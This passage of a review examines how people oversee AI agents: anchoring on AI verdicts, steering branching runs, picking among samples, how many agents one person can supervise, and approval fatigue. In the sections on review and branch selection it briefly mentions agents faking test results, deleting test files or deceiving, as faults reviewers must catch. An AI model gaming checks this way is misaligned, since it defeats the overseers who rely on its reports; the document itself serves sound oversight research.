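*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that these figures may not apply directly to everyday practice, because the system was simulated and was wrong on 30% of the 40 cases.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared nine readers' assessments of 20 brain scans with and without AI, which shows more clearly what the AI changed. Some of the AI's findings were false. On the scans with false findings, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 ratings without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers chose it in 19 of 30 both times. Experience protected readers much more here than in the mammography study, though 30 ratings per group could easily miss a small effect.

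A study can easily overstate the AI's influence if it doesn't record how reviewers answer without AI help. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. That count would include mistakes the trainees would have made on their own.

### What a flag adds

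*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the order of human and AI judgement matters. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each showed. The AI gave a confidence level for every finding, and a red triangle marked those at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the output and could revise them.

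Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% in the other group. The effect is clearer close to the 60% line, where a small rise in confidence makes a flag appear:

| AI confidence | Reported when AI came first | Reported when AI came second |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no flag | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, flag | 48% | 40% |

The share of findings reported rises by 28 points in the first group and 15 in the second. The second group made nearly all its decisions before seeing any flags, so its rise probably reflects differences in the X-rays. The extra 13 points in the first group are a rough estimate of what the flag added.

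Most of this effect came from minor findings. The two groups reported 67% and 65% of the flagged findings that need immediate care, and 76% and 65% of the other flagged findings. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the critical findings.

Anchoring did little harm overall, because the AI was right on 94% of findings and the radiologists on about 90%. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, seeing the AI's answer first was associated with slightly higher accuracy when the answer was right (96% against 94%) and slightly lower accuracy when it was wrong (62% against 66%). These differences could be due to chance.

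### Suggested numbers, views and labels

People can still be anchored when they have the data in front of them. In Cho, Wesslen and colleagues' *The Anchoring Effect in Decision-Making with Visual Analytics* (2017), 81 people spent about 25 minutes with software that maps events mentioned on Twitter, and then estimated the number of protests in California over two weeks. Before giving an estimate, some had to say whether the number was higher or lower than 8, and others whether it was higher or lower than 152. Their average estimates were 21.1 and 52.7, a difference equal to 22% of the gap between the anchors.

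Cho and colleagues also showed each person a training video that started from either the map or the calendar. Those who saw the map video spent more time using the map, but the choice of video had no detectable effect on the final estimate. *Investigating Effects of Visual Anchors on Decision-Making about Misinformation*, a follow-up by Wesslen, Santhanam and colleagues, found that training videos and strategy hints could affect speed, confidence and sometimes accuracy. A tutorial for a review tool could have similar effects if it always begins with the same view.

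The closest evidence to reviewing model output comes from labelling text. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled quotations from community conversations by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a model, either in a list or already highlighted as answers.

The majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested when they worked without seeing the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw them. All five people who labelled a quotation agreed on 8% of the suggested labels without help and on 38% when the labels were already highlighted. People followed a list headed "Suggested tags from AI" about as readily as an unmarked one.

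The extra agreement would change a study's conclusions, though it doesn't prove that people were wrong, because these themes are partly a matter of opinion. For example, the theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 quotations to 19. GPT-4's F1 score also rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues graded the same labels against people who had seen its suggestions. A team that checks an AI judge against reviewers who saw its verdicts would overrate the judge in the same way.

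The suggestions didn't save time either. People took 66 to 79 seconds per quotation with GPT-4's suggested labels and 54 seconds without them, though those who saw suggestions also had to answer an extra question about them.

### Judging before seeing the AI verdict

A simple remedy is to hide the AI's verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own, so that it can't influence their first judgement. This didn't slow the veterinary radiologists, who averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray whether they saw the AI's verdict before or after giving their own.

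However, people who judge first may ignore the AI. The radiologists who did so changed only 70 of their 10,560 decisions, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. Their own first answer may have become the anchor. They called the AI useful on 17% of X-rays, compared with 36% in the other group, though with so few participants this gap could be due to chance. Because the AI was more accurate than they were, they probably rejected some correct advice.

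It may help to have someone other than the original reviewer settle disagreements, because that person has less reason to defend the first decision. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what multilingual text reveals about its speaker, annotators chose their labels before seeing the model's. An expert then reviewed a set of cases selected for disagreement. In several of them, the model had identified evidence that the annotators had overlooked, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian.

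### Other forcing steps

Asking for a judgement first is one *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts a quick decision so that people think it through. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such steps in a study of 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

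Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (implied by the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

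The forcing steps reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. People still did worse on questions with wrong suggestions than they did with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people also used correct suggestions less. Forcing steps are therefore most useful when following a wrong verdict does more harm than ignoring a right one. The three steps didn't differ significantly from one another.

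People found the forcing steps more complex. They also liked and trusted the AI slightly less with them, though the differences in liking and trust weren't statistically significant. Across all the AI designs, people who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. A team that chooses its review tool by user ratings could therefore pick one that anchors its reviewers more.

Dratsch suggested milder measures to RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America: showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities may not be enough on its own. The veterinary radiologists could see the AI's confidence and still responded to the flags, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding a confidence level to uncertain suggestions.

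### Random order

Shuffling the runs prevents the same run from always benefiting from its position. Suppose each reviewer gives one point too many to whichever of four runs comes first. If run A is always first, it gets the extra point from everyone. If each reviewer sees a different random order, each run gains a quarter of a point on average, so comparing the four averages is fair.

But a reviewer who read run C first still rated it one point too high. If only one person reads each run, shuffling makes the error unpredictable but no smaller. Shuffling also doesn't reduce anchoring on an AI score, because the score stays with its run in any order.

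Random order seems to conflict with triage, which puts the most suspicious runs first. A tool can partly combine the two by using the AI's ranking to choose which runs to review each day, then shuffling those runs and hiding their ranks.

### Showing several answers

A single answer can anchor a reviewer, much as a single forecast track can. Showing ten answers to the same prompt lets the reviewer see where they disagree, which can reduce reliance. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people's answers matched a model's 85% of the time when its response was consistent and 62% of the time when it was inconsistent.

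It is less clear that showing people extra answers improves trust in general. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people one answer and sets of ten answers to a question, and found no significant effect on trust. Reif and colleagues cite this study as showing that a single answer fosters undue trust, but that was the study's hypothesis, and only its interviews support it.

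In those interviews, people drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of display. One took varied answers as a sign that the model had "no idea what it's talking about", while another thought they made it look knowledgeable. A third said "I wouldn't even check Google" if the main answer stayed the same.

That last habit is risky because a model can repeat a mistake. One published display shows ten answers to a riddle about which of three girls has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten begin by naming Keira, who is the oldest child in her family, so a reader who went with the majority would be wrong.

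*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) focuses on whether people can understand accurate information when several AI answers are wrong or inconsistent. That understanding is a better goal for a review tool than a particular level of trust. The riddle suggests that the tool should count conflicting answers and also direct people to the reasoning behind them.

### Independent double review

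A second reviewer helps with anchoring only if the two reviewers don't share an anchor. Suppose the pass mark is 5 and each reviewer would rate a run 3 on their own. If both see an AI score of 9 and it pulls their ratings up to 5.4, they agree and the run passes. If only one sees the score, their ratings are 5.4 and 3. The average of 4.2 is below the pass mark, and the gap between the ratings is a reason to check the run.

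Agreement among reviewers is therefore weak evidence when they have all seen the same AI output. The veterinary radiologists also agreed with one another more when they saw the AI's findings first.

Reading everything twice halves the number of runs a team can cover. Having one person do both readings saves no time and requires a delay between them so that the first doesn't influence the second. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, left six weeks between readings without AI and readings with it.

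It takes less work to call in a second person only when the first reviewer and the AI judge disagree on whether an output passes. The radiologists who judged first ended up disagreeing with the AI on 11% of findings, so only those would have needed a second opinion. The second person should also read a few random cases on which the reviewer and the AI agree, in case both are wrong.

### When flags should come first

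The drawback of hiding all AI output is that reviewers lose the flags and highlights that show them where to look. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed their ratings after seeing an AI's output. Their reasons were split fairly evenly between the AI pointing out something they had missed, trusting the AI more than their own judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

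A display could keep much of the benefit by showing reviewers where to look without giving a verdict. In the train-ticket run, "Compare lines 58 and 143" would lead a reviewer to the duplicates that the agent removed too late, while "Risk: 9 out of 10" would mainly give them a number to adjust from. A location alone would probably still anchor the reviewer, though less strongly, because it suggests that something is wrong there and that the rest is fine.

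Reviewers should see the AI's flags before they start reading when a run is too long to read in full and they can quickly confirm the suspected fault, such as a deleted test file. A wrong flag then takes a few minutes to rule out. Reviewers should judge the run before seeing the AI's flags or score when the verdict depends on interpretation, such as whether an agent meant to deceive someone, or when the team will use their ratings to measure the AI judge. They should also judge first when a low AI score could let a dangerous run through and nobody else will read it.

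Many reviews involve both situations. For these, the tool can show the flagged locations at the start and hide the scores and rationales until the reviewer has recorded a rating. If the team saves the ratings from before and after the scores and rationales are shown, it can measure how far reviewers move toward the AI score. For runs with a known outcome, it can also check whether moving made them more accurate.

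## How can a person steer branching runs?

A reviewer who finds a fault in a run may be able to go back to a point before the fault, change something and let the model continue. This creates a second branch that matches the original run up to that point. Steering then means deciding where to branch, what to change and which branch to keep.

### Loom

Loom is a writing tool that displays a model's text as a tree. Janus, who writes about language models, described it in 2021. According to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, the user enters a prompt and chooses how many continuations the model generates and how long they are. The user can extend any of them, or return to an earlier point and generate more. In the public version, *loom* by socketteer, users can also split a passage, move it to another part of the tree, or save an edit as a new branch beside the original.

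Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, tested an interface of this kind with five people, who wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with GPT-3. Three reported a new sense of creative freedom, but Reynolds and McDonell did not compare the interface with another tool.

Reynolds and McDonell also considered where a tree should branch. Branching at fixed intervals works poorly because one token sometimes has a probability over 99%, and any alternative makes little sense. Their method draws different tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, a token with a probability of 99% will almost always get the only branch. If the most likely tokens have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 15%, there will be at least three branches. The method is less useful for finding rare failures because a continuation with a 1% chance will usually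 get no branch.

In 2023 Loom became the main example of a tool for "cyborgism", a proposal to speed up AI safety research without relying on autonomous agents. The model would supply text and ideas, and the person would direct it toward their own goals by cutting branches that drift and extending useful ones. The person would also learn how the model behaves by choosing repeatedly. The evidence for these benefits is mostly anecdotal.

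The person's control is also incomplete because the model determines which continuations are available. Reynolds and McDonell found that when generating text was easy and editing it was hard, people became passive and relied almost entirely on what the model wrote. Someone who picks from ten continuations at every step also has to read ten times as much text as they keep, which would take about 25 hours for a 50,000-token run.

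### The operations

An agent has a plan, tools and files as well as text, so there are more ways to intervene:

| Operation | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Edit a plan | Changes the steps the agent intends to take |
| Pause | Halts the agent but keeps its state, so that it can resume |
| Approve | Allows or refuses a proposed action before it happens |
| Take over | Acts directly in the agent's browser or files, then hands back control |
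| Rewind | Restores an earlier checkpoint |
| Change a message | Replaces text in the record, so that later steps respond to the new text |
| Resample | Lets the model continue again from a checkpoint with nothing changed |
| Fork | Starts a new branch from a checkpoint and keeps the old one |
| Merge | Combines parts of two branches |
| Discard | Stops work on a branch and leaves it out of the result |

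Software that rewinds without forking overwrites the old branch, so nobody can compare the two afterwards.

Merging branches is much easier for stories than for agent runs. Suppose one branch of the train-ticket run removes the duplicates and another loads the missing rows. A person could combine the two tables, but neither agent's conversation would describe the combined table correctly. It may be safer to continue one branch and give its agent the other branch's table as new input.

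### What a checkpoint has to save

In Loom, the text is almost the whole state, so a user can restart from any point in the tree. An agent's state is spread over several places:

| Part of the state | What can happen if the checkpoint omits it |
|---|---|
| Conversation and memory | The agent relies on steps that the rewind has undone |
| Files | The agent finds changes from the abandoned branch |
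| Model, instructions and settings | The new branch differs for reasons unrelated to the reviewer's change |
| Open web pages and running programs | The agent tries to use something that is no longer there |
| Outside systems | The agent repeats an order that has already gone through |

For example, suppose the train-ticket agent deletes the duplicates from bookings.csv itself, and a reviewer then rewinds the conversation but not the file. The agent will find a file without duplicates, so the rerun can't show whether it would have removed them in time.

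A perfect checkpoint is often impossible. AGDebugger, a tool for debugging teams of agents, saves a checkpoint of each agent's state before the agent processes a message. For an agent that browses the web, the checkpoint includes the page's address and scroll position, but not the programs running in the page or the state of the website's servers. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) calls this "good enough" because the agent returns to roughly where it was and reconsiders its situation before continuing.

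### Actions that can't be rewound

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't unsend an email, and an agent that continues 20 times from just before the email may send 20 emails. Hutter and Pradel's debugger, AgentStepper, partly solves this problem by letting developers edit a tool call before it runs and edit the output that the agent receives. They could replace the real email with a harmless command and a made-up confirmation. The rerun then shows how the agent responds to that confirmation, which may differ from what the real system would have returned.

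Otherwise, the person has to intervene before the action. In Magentic-UI, the web-browsing system from the earlier studies of error finding, developers label each type of action by whether it can be undone. The system always asks for approval before uploading a file and never before scrolling. Clicking a button could be harmless or irreversible, so a language model decides whether to ask (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). If that model wrongly treats a purchase as harmless, the purchase goes ahead without the person's approval.

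Approving or rejecting an action also gives the person little say in what the agent does instead. Four of the 12 people in a study of Magentic-UI wanted a third option besides yes and no.

### Changing a message

AGDebugger lets a user pause a team of agents, send a message to one or all of them, or rewind to an earlier message and edit it. Every rewind creates a fork, which appears as a new column beside the old one.

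Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger in two parts. In the first, six people looked for errors in two failed runs, using AGDebugger for one and a version that couldn't rewind for the other. They described the errors equally well with both, though five preferred AGDebugger. They typically read for about 10 of their 15 minutes before editing anything.

Eight other people then received a list of known errors and had 30 minutes to steer a failed run to the right answer. One task asked for the number of at-bats in 1977 by the Yankee who had the most walks that season. The browsing agent had misread the table of statistics, and the agent team tended to report a more famous player's figure. Of the 24 edits participants made across the two tasks, 14 made an instruction more specific, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan.

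Only two of the eight reached the correct answer, although participants gave the rewind feature an average rating of 4.9 out of 5. Some of the failed edits asked for things the agents couldn't do. For example, the browsing agent handled one task per instruction, so telling it to visit three websites didn't work. In other cases the agents seemed to ignore the edit, possibly because a long conversation outweighed it. One participant eventually wrote in capitals that the agent should not summarize the whole page.

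Both successful participants had edited messages near the beginning. This is consistent with late edits having less influence, but two cases are too few to establish it.

### Changing the plan

Magentic-UI shows its plan as a list of steps in plain language, and the agent starts only after the user accepts it. The user can edit the steps, pause the agent later, or take over its browser.

In the study with the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks, people often edited the plan before the run to add their own preferences. Changing the plan during the run worked less reliably, and one participant complained that the agent had "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four people asked to change a completed step and rerun from there. Magentic-UI saves snapshots so that users can resume a session, but it didn't let them rerun from an edited step.

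Mozannar and colleagues also used language models to simulate the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The agents answered 30.3% of the questions correctly on their own and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question. The simulated user commented on the agents' plans, and the agents asked it for help on only 10% of questions.

Steering accounts for only part of this improvement. The simulated user also supplied the final answer on the 18% of questions where the agents gave none, and it sometimes revealed the correct answer by accident. The agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so current agents would probably do much better alone and have less to gain.

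### Redirecting parallel work

AdaLens is an interface for agents that analyse data in several parallel threads. Users can create, launch, pause, modify or terminate a thread without stopping the others. They can also click on a finding and choose "focus", "ignore" or "elaborate" to influence what the agent plans next. This choice doesn't affect threads that are already running.

*AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study in which an analyst wanted to know what a column named "hot_degree" measured in a set of Twitter posts. The agent proposed two threads, one for numerical columns and one for categories and yes-or-no values. The analyst paused both, terminated the second and launched the first. That thread identified three related columns, and the analyst created another to model hot_degree from them. The model explained about 95% of the variation, so dropping the other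 thread probably lost little here, but the only way to learn what a terminated thread would have found is to run it later.

Twelve students then tried the interface. It scored 87 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and nine students used "focus" or "elaborate" unprompted. Two pointed out that they still had to keep up with the agent to steer it well. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the interface with another one or measure whether steering made the analyses more accurate.

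AgentGUI lets users interrupt an agent, rewrite its task or change the model partway through a run, so a stronger model can take over when a weaker one gets stuck. Its displays helped people look up facts about a run, but the user study by Zhao and colleagues covered only how well people read finished runs. They list live steering by people as future work.

### Did the change make the difference?

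Suppose a reviewer rewinds the train-ticket run to just before line 58, where the agent calculates the total, and adds the instruction "Remove duplicates first". This time the agent does so. The instruction may have worked, but the agent might have done the same without it. If 30% of unchanged reruns get the order right, a useless edit will also appear to work 30% of the time. Someone who tries five useless edits, one after another, has an 83% chance of seeing at least one apparent success:

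1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83.

The solution is to rerun both versions many times from the same checkpoint. Suppose the agent gets the order right in 6 of 20 unchanged reruns and in 14 of 20 with the instruction. The estimated effect is 70% − 30% = 40 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7/20 + 0.7 × 0.3/20) = 0.145.

The approximate 95% confidence interval is therefore 12 to 68 points. The instruction almost certainly helps, but it isn't clear how much. Narrowing the margin to 10 points either way would take about 160 reruns of each version.

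The original run shouldn't count as one of the unchanged reruns, because the reviewer chose it for having failed. If the agent uses live websites, it is also better to alternate runs of the two versions, so that a change to a website affects both equally.

Checkpoints shorten these comparisons because each rerun skips the first 57 lines. The developers Epperson and colleagues interviewed had to restart their agents from the beginning to test any change. Resampling without an edit can also help locate a fault. If half the reruns from one checkpoint succeed but almost none from the next do, the step between them probably caused the failure.

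The estimate applies only to the outcome the reviewer counted. Removing the duplicates in time wouldn't restore the 12 missing rows, so the total would still be wrong. The same instruction might also have no effect on a different task.

The test of AgentGUI's automated manager shows why the unchanged reruns matter. The manager is a language model that checks an agent's work and tells it what to fix. Agents had to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient's records, with 50 runs for each of four model sizes. After one check, average completion rose at every size, for example from 44% to 78% for one of the smaller models. But no comparison group got another turn without the manager's feedback, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time. The scoring also checked only that the files existed, not that their contents were right.

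### Picking the best-looking branch

Forking also lets a person generate many branches and keep the best one. This is risky if a flaw can make a branch look better. For instance, an agent that fakes its test results will appear to pass every test.

Suppose that 1% of samples contain a hidden flaw that makes them look better than every sound sample. Someone who picks the best-looking of n samples will pick a flawed one whenever there is at least one among them, which has a probability of

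1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Samples | Chance of picking a flawed one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |

The model is no worse in the last row than in the first, but the person is choosing from more samples, so a flawed one is more likely to appear and be picked. This is the worst case, since if the flaw didn't affect how a sample looks, the chance of picking a flawed one would stay at 1% however many samples there were.

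Repeated choices increase the risk. A person who picks the best-looking of ten continuations at each of ten points sees 100 continuations. If each has a 1% chance of such a flaw, the chance of picking at least one flawed continuation is 63%.

Selection can also distort an analysis even when the agent works correctly. In the second AdaLens case study, an analyst picked out a striking pattern from a single basketball game. One player had blocked another's shots more often in the first period than in the third, and the analyst asked the agent to explain why. An agent that looks for enough patterns will find some that are due to chance, and it can probably write a plausible explanation for those too.

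**Separate checks.** A person can test the chosen sample in a way that doesn't depend on its appearance, such as running the tests again on a clean machine. Suppose this check catches 80% of flawed samples, and the person moves to the next-best sample whenever one fails. With 50 samples, the chance of ending up with a flawed one falls from 39.5% to 9.5%, about the same as picking from ten without a check. The same flaw could also make the agent's own test report misleading, so a check that relies on that report might catch nothing.

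**Criteria fixed beforehand.** AgentGUI's manager turns the task into a list of criteria before it gathers evidence, which makes it harder to bend the criteria to fit an impressive result. Fixed criteria don't solve the selection problem if the person still uses them to find the highest scorer. It is safer to set a pass mark and choose at random among the samples that reach it. If every flawed sample passes and 40% of sound ones do, the chance of choosing a flawed one is

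0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.4) = 2.5%,

and it stays at 2.5% however many samples there are. The drawback is that the person gives up the best sound sample for one that is merely good enough.

**Sampling for disagreement.** A reviewer can also use the extra samples to look for differences instead of a winner. When the best-looking of 50 samples is flawed, it is the only flawed one about 77% of the time. The reviewer could therefore check whether it did anything that no other sample did, such as editing a test file or reporting a different total. Some differences will be harmless or improvements, so the reviewer still has to read those passages. The comparison also won't reveal a flaw that leaves no visible difference, or a mistake that all 50 samples share.

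## How many agents can one person supervise at once?

While a person compares branches of one run, their other agents may be waiting for an answer or carrying on with a mistake. How many agents someone can supervise depends on how long each can work unattended and how much attention it then needs. Robotics researchers expressed this as a formula more than twenty years ago.

### The fan-out model

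Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*, which is how long a person can ignore it before it stops performing acceptably. *Interaction time* is how long the person needs to get it working well again. *Fan-out* is the number of robots one person can operate:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. During those 20 minutes the person can attend to four other agents, so the fan-out is 20/5 + 1 = 5.

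Five minutes may be enough to read a summary and answer a question. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the fan-out is 20/15 + 1, or about 2.3, so the person can supervise two agents. Someone who runs five anyway must leave agents waiting or cut the reviews short.

Fan-out can't show whether an interface is good for oversight. Shorter interactions raise fan-out, as Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out*, but a display can shorten interactions either by making errors easier to find or by encouraging people to look less. Olsen and Goodrich aimed to reduce interaction effort without making the work less effective, and for a reviewer, effective work includes catching failures.

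Neglect time is also easy to overestimate. If an agent picks the wrong file after 6 minutes but reports back after 20, its neglect time is 6 minutes, and the fan-out with 5-minute interactions is 2.2. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) measured how well robots tolerate neglect by giving their operators a second task. A similar test for AI agents would have to grade the work at several points, as well as measure how long each agent runs before asking for help.

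Neglect time varies widely even within one product. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of turns exceeded 45 minutes. If each turn needs 5 minutes of attention, the formula gives a fan-out of about 1 for the median turn and 10 for a 45-minute turn. The data end in January 2026, and typical turns may be longer now.

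### Waiting and switching

The formula assumes that each agent needs help just as the person finishes with another. In practice, several may need it at once. The table shows what happens if the 20 minutes of work and 5 minutes of attention are only averages, and both vary at random (following exponential distributions):

| Agents | Average wait for attention | Share of time the person is busy |
|---|---|---|
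| 3 | 2.3 minutes | 55% |
| 5 | 6.2 minutes | 80% |
| 8 | 16.3 minutes | 97% |

With five agents, requests wait about six minutes on average even though the person is free a fifth of the time. A wait does little harm if the agent has paused safely, but it can be serious if the agent is still doing damage.

Switching between agents adds to the interaction time. If a person needs 3 minutes to remember what an agent was doing before spending 5 minutes helping it, the fan-out falls from 5 to 3.5.

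In 2008, Mary Cummings and a colleague estimated the effect of such delays using a simulation of one person supervising several drones. They included the time operators needed to reorient themselves, the time drones spent in a queue, and the time before an operator noticed that a drone needed attention. Together, these reduced the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67%, with the delay in noticing as the largest cause. Even when the drones called on the operator only for exceptions, delays reduced the number by 36%. In the example above, the same reductions would cut five agents to about two or three, though AI agents may behave quite differently from drones.

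The drones also worked independently, and Crandall and colleagues make a similar assumption for teams of robots. But coding agents often edit the same project, so the person has to check how their changes fit together, and each review takes longer as the number of agents grows.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The most detailed account of people working with many AI agents is *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a company that makes such agents. It found that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organization, the ratio was 19 to 1.

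These ratios compare agent hours with employee hours, so they are not fan-outs. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that the count adds up the hours of all sub-agents, so one session with ten sub-agents can log ten agent hours in an hour. The ratios also assume a 40-hour work week, so six to one means 240 agent hours per employee per week. That could be six agents running during office hours, or one or two running around the clock.

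Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that about 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions was spent waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck for what agents produce. The fan-out model shows why the waiting is hard to interpret. An agent that works for 20 minutes and then waits for 80 could belong to someone rotating through 20 agents and giving each 5 minutes, or to someone with one agent who has gone to a meeting.

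Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, adds that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent waiting because someone is reading its work carefully may be a good sign for oversight.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours of reading per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
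|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Non-technical employees overall would need about half the work week to do the reading. Engineers would need 424 hours to read roughly 8.5 million tokens per person, but a week has only 168 hours. The estimate counts only what the agents wrote, so checking that text against the files and web pages they read would take longer.

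Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as planning for other agents, reviewing their output and building dashboards to monitor them. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%. Some employees have an agent that sorts the requests from their other agents. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes the 22% as a share of employees' time, but it is a share of sessions. An automated classifier estimated it from 2,000 one-line chat summaries. Someone could spend most of the day thinking about meta-work but few sessions on it, or the reverse.

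Logs like these record how much agents ran, how long they waited and how much they wrote, but not whether anyone read the output or how many errors got through. The study's closest measure of this is a comparison of code that agents and people wrote in the same month and the same part of a project. Colleagues deleted or reversed the two kinds of code at similar rates. This is some evidence that the agents' code wasn't much worse, but colleagues wouldn't have reversed faults they hadn't noticed.

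It is also unclear how far the findings apply outside Anthropic. Its employees have unusual access to its models and a reason to use them, and the company tripled in size within a year. It hasn't published the raw data, and researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study because Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market soon.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to *approval fatigue*, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". If five agents each ask for permission 12 times an hour, a person who spends a minute on each request will spend the whole hour on them. At ten seconds each, the requests take ten minutes, but ten seconds isn't enough to understand an unfamiliar command.

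Users can avoid permission requests by running the agent in a sandbox, which isolates its tools from anything they could damage, but someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability. They can also turn the requests off, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Auto mode is a compromise in which software screens the agent's actions.

*The human in the loop illusion*, a security newsletter, reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Judging their oversight requires knowing how often they refuse dangerous requests, which an overall approval rate doesn't measure.

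Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one. In Anthropic's data on agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be moving from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

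This could be a better use of attention, but the data don't show that it catches more errors. Users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop a bad action by refusing it and have to interrupt instead, so interruptions might rise even if vigilance fell. Anthropic also notes that approving every action is the default, so some of the change may be people adjusting their settings. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start. The Decoder regards the rise in interruptions as small, though the rate nearly doubled.

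### Losing the skills that oversight needs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that as industrial automation handles more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about what is going on. This leaves them least prepared when the system fails and they have to take over.

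The argument is about people losing the skill to recognize errors. This happens more slowly than automation complacency, in which a person who could find an error doesn't look for it. Someone who has lost the skill may look carefully and still miss the error. In an earlier study of Anthropic's staff, some engineers worried about losing the deeper skills needed to write and critique code. Beginners may never acquire those skills. The share of junior people among Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and Hochstein warns that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of senior engineers.

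Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. A tired person approves a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. If the developer treats the approval as a sign of success, training will favor such plans over ones that expose their weak points. The next overseer then has even less reason to look closely.

Much of the cited evidence that people get worse at supervising agents over time is indirect. It includes research on older kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their own experience, and an experiment that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. To show whether supervisors get worse, and how quickly, a study would need to follow them over months of supervising agents and test them on known errors.

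One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize partway through a long plan. The disagreement depends on whether practice at supervising agents builds a separate skill. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which is consistent with such a skill, but an interruption helps only if the agent was doing something wrong.

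In their view, people need skill to use what a display shows, so better displays alone wouldn't be enough. They suggest that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, take enforced breaks, and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. Someone who works unaided one day in five has a fifth less time for their agents, so maintaining the skill reduces how many they can supervise. Employers could also track whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, though this is a form of workplace surveillance and people may learn to leave a page open longer.

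### Which request should come first?

When several agents need attention, the interface has to rank their requests, but agents often signal urgency badly. An engineer at Anthropic compared them to children, one of whom says "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency" in the same tone as another who is bleeding.

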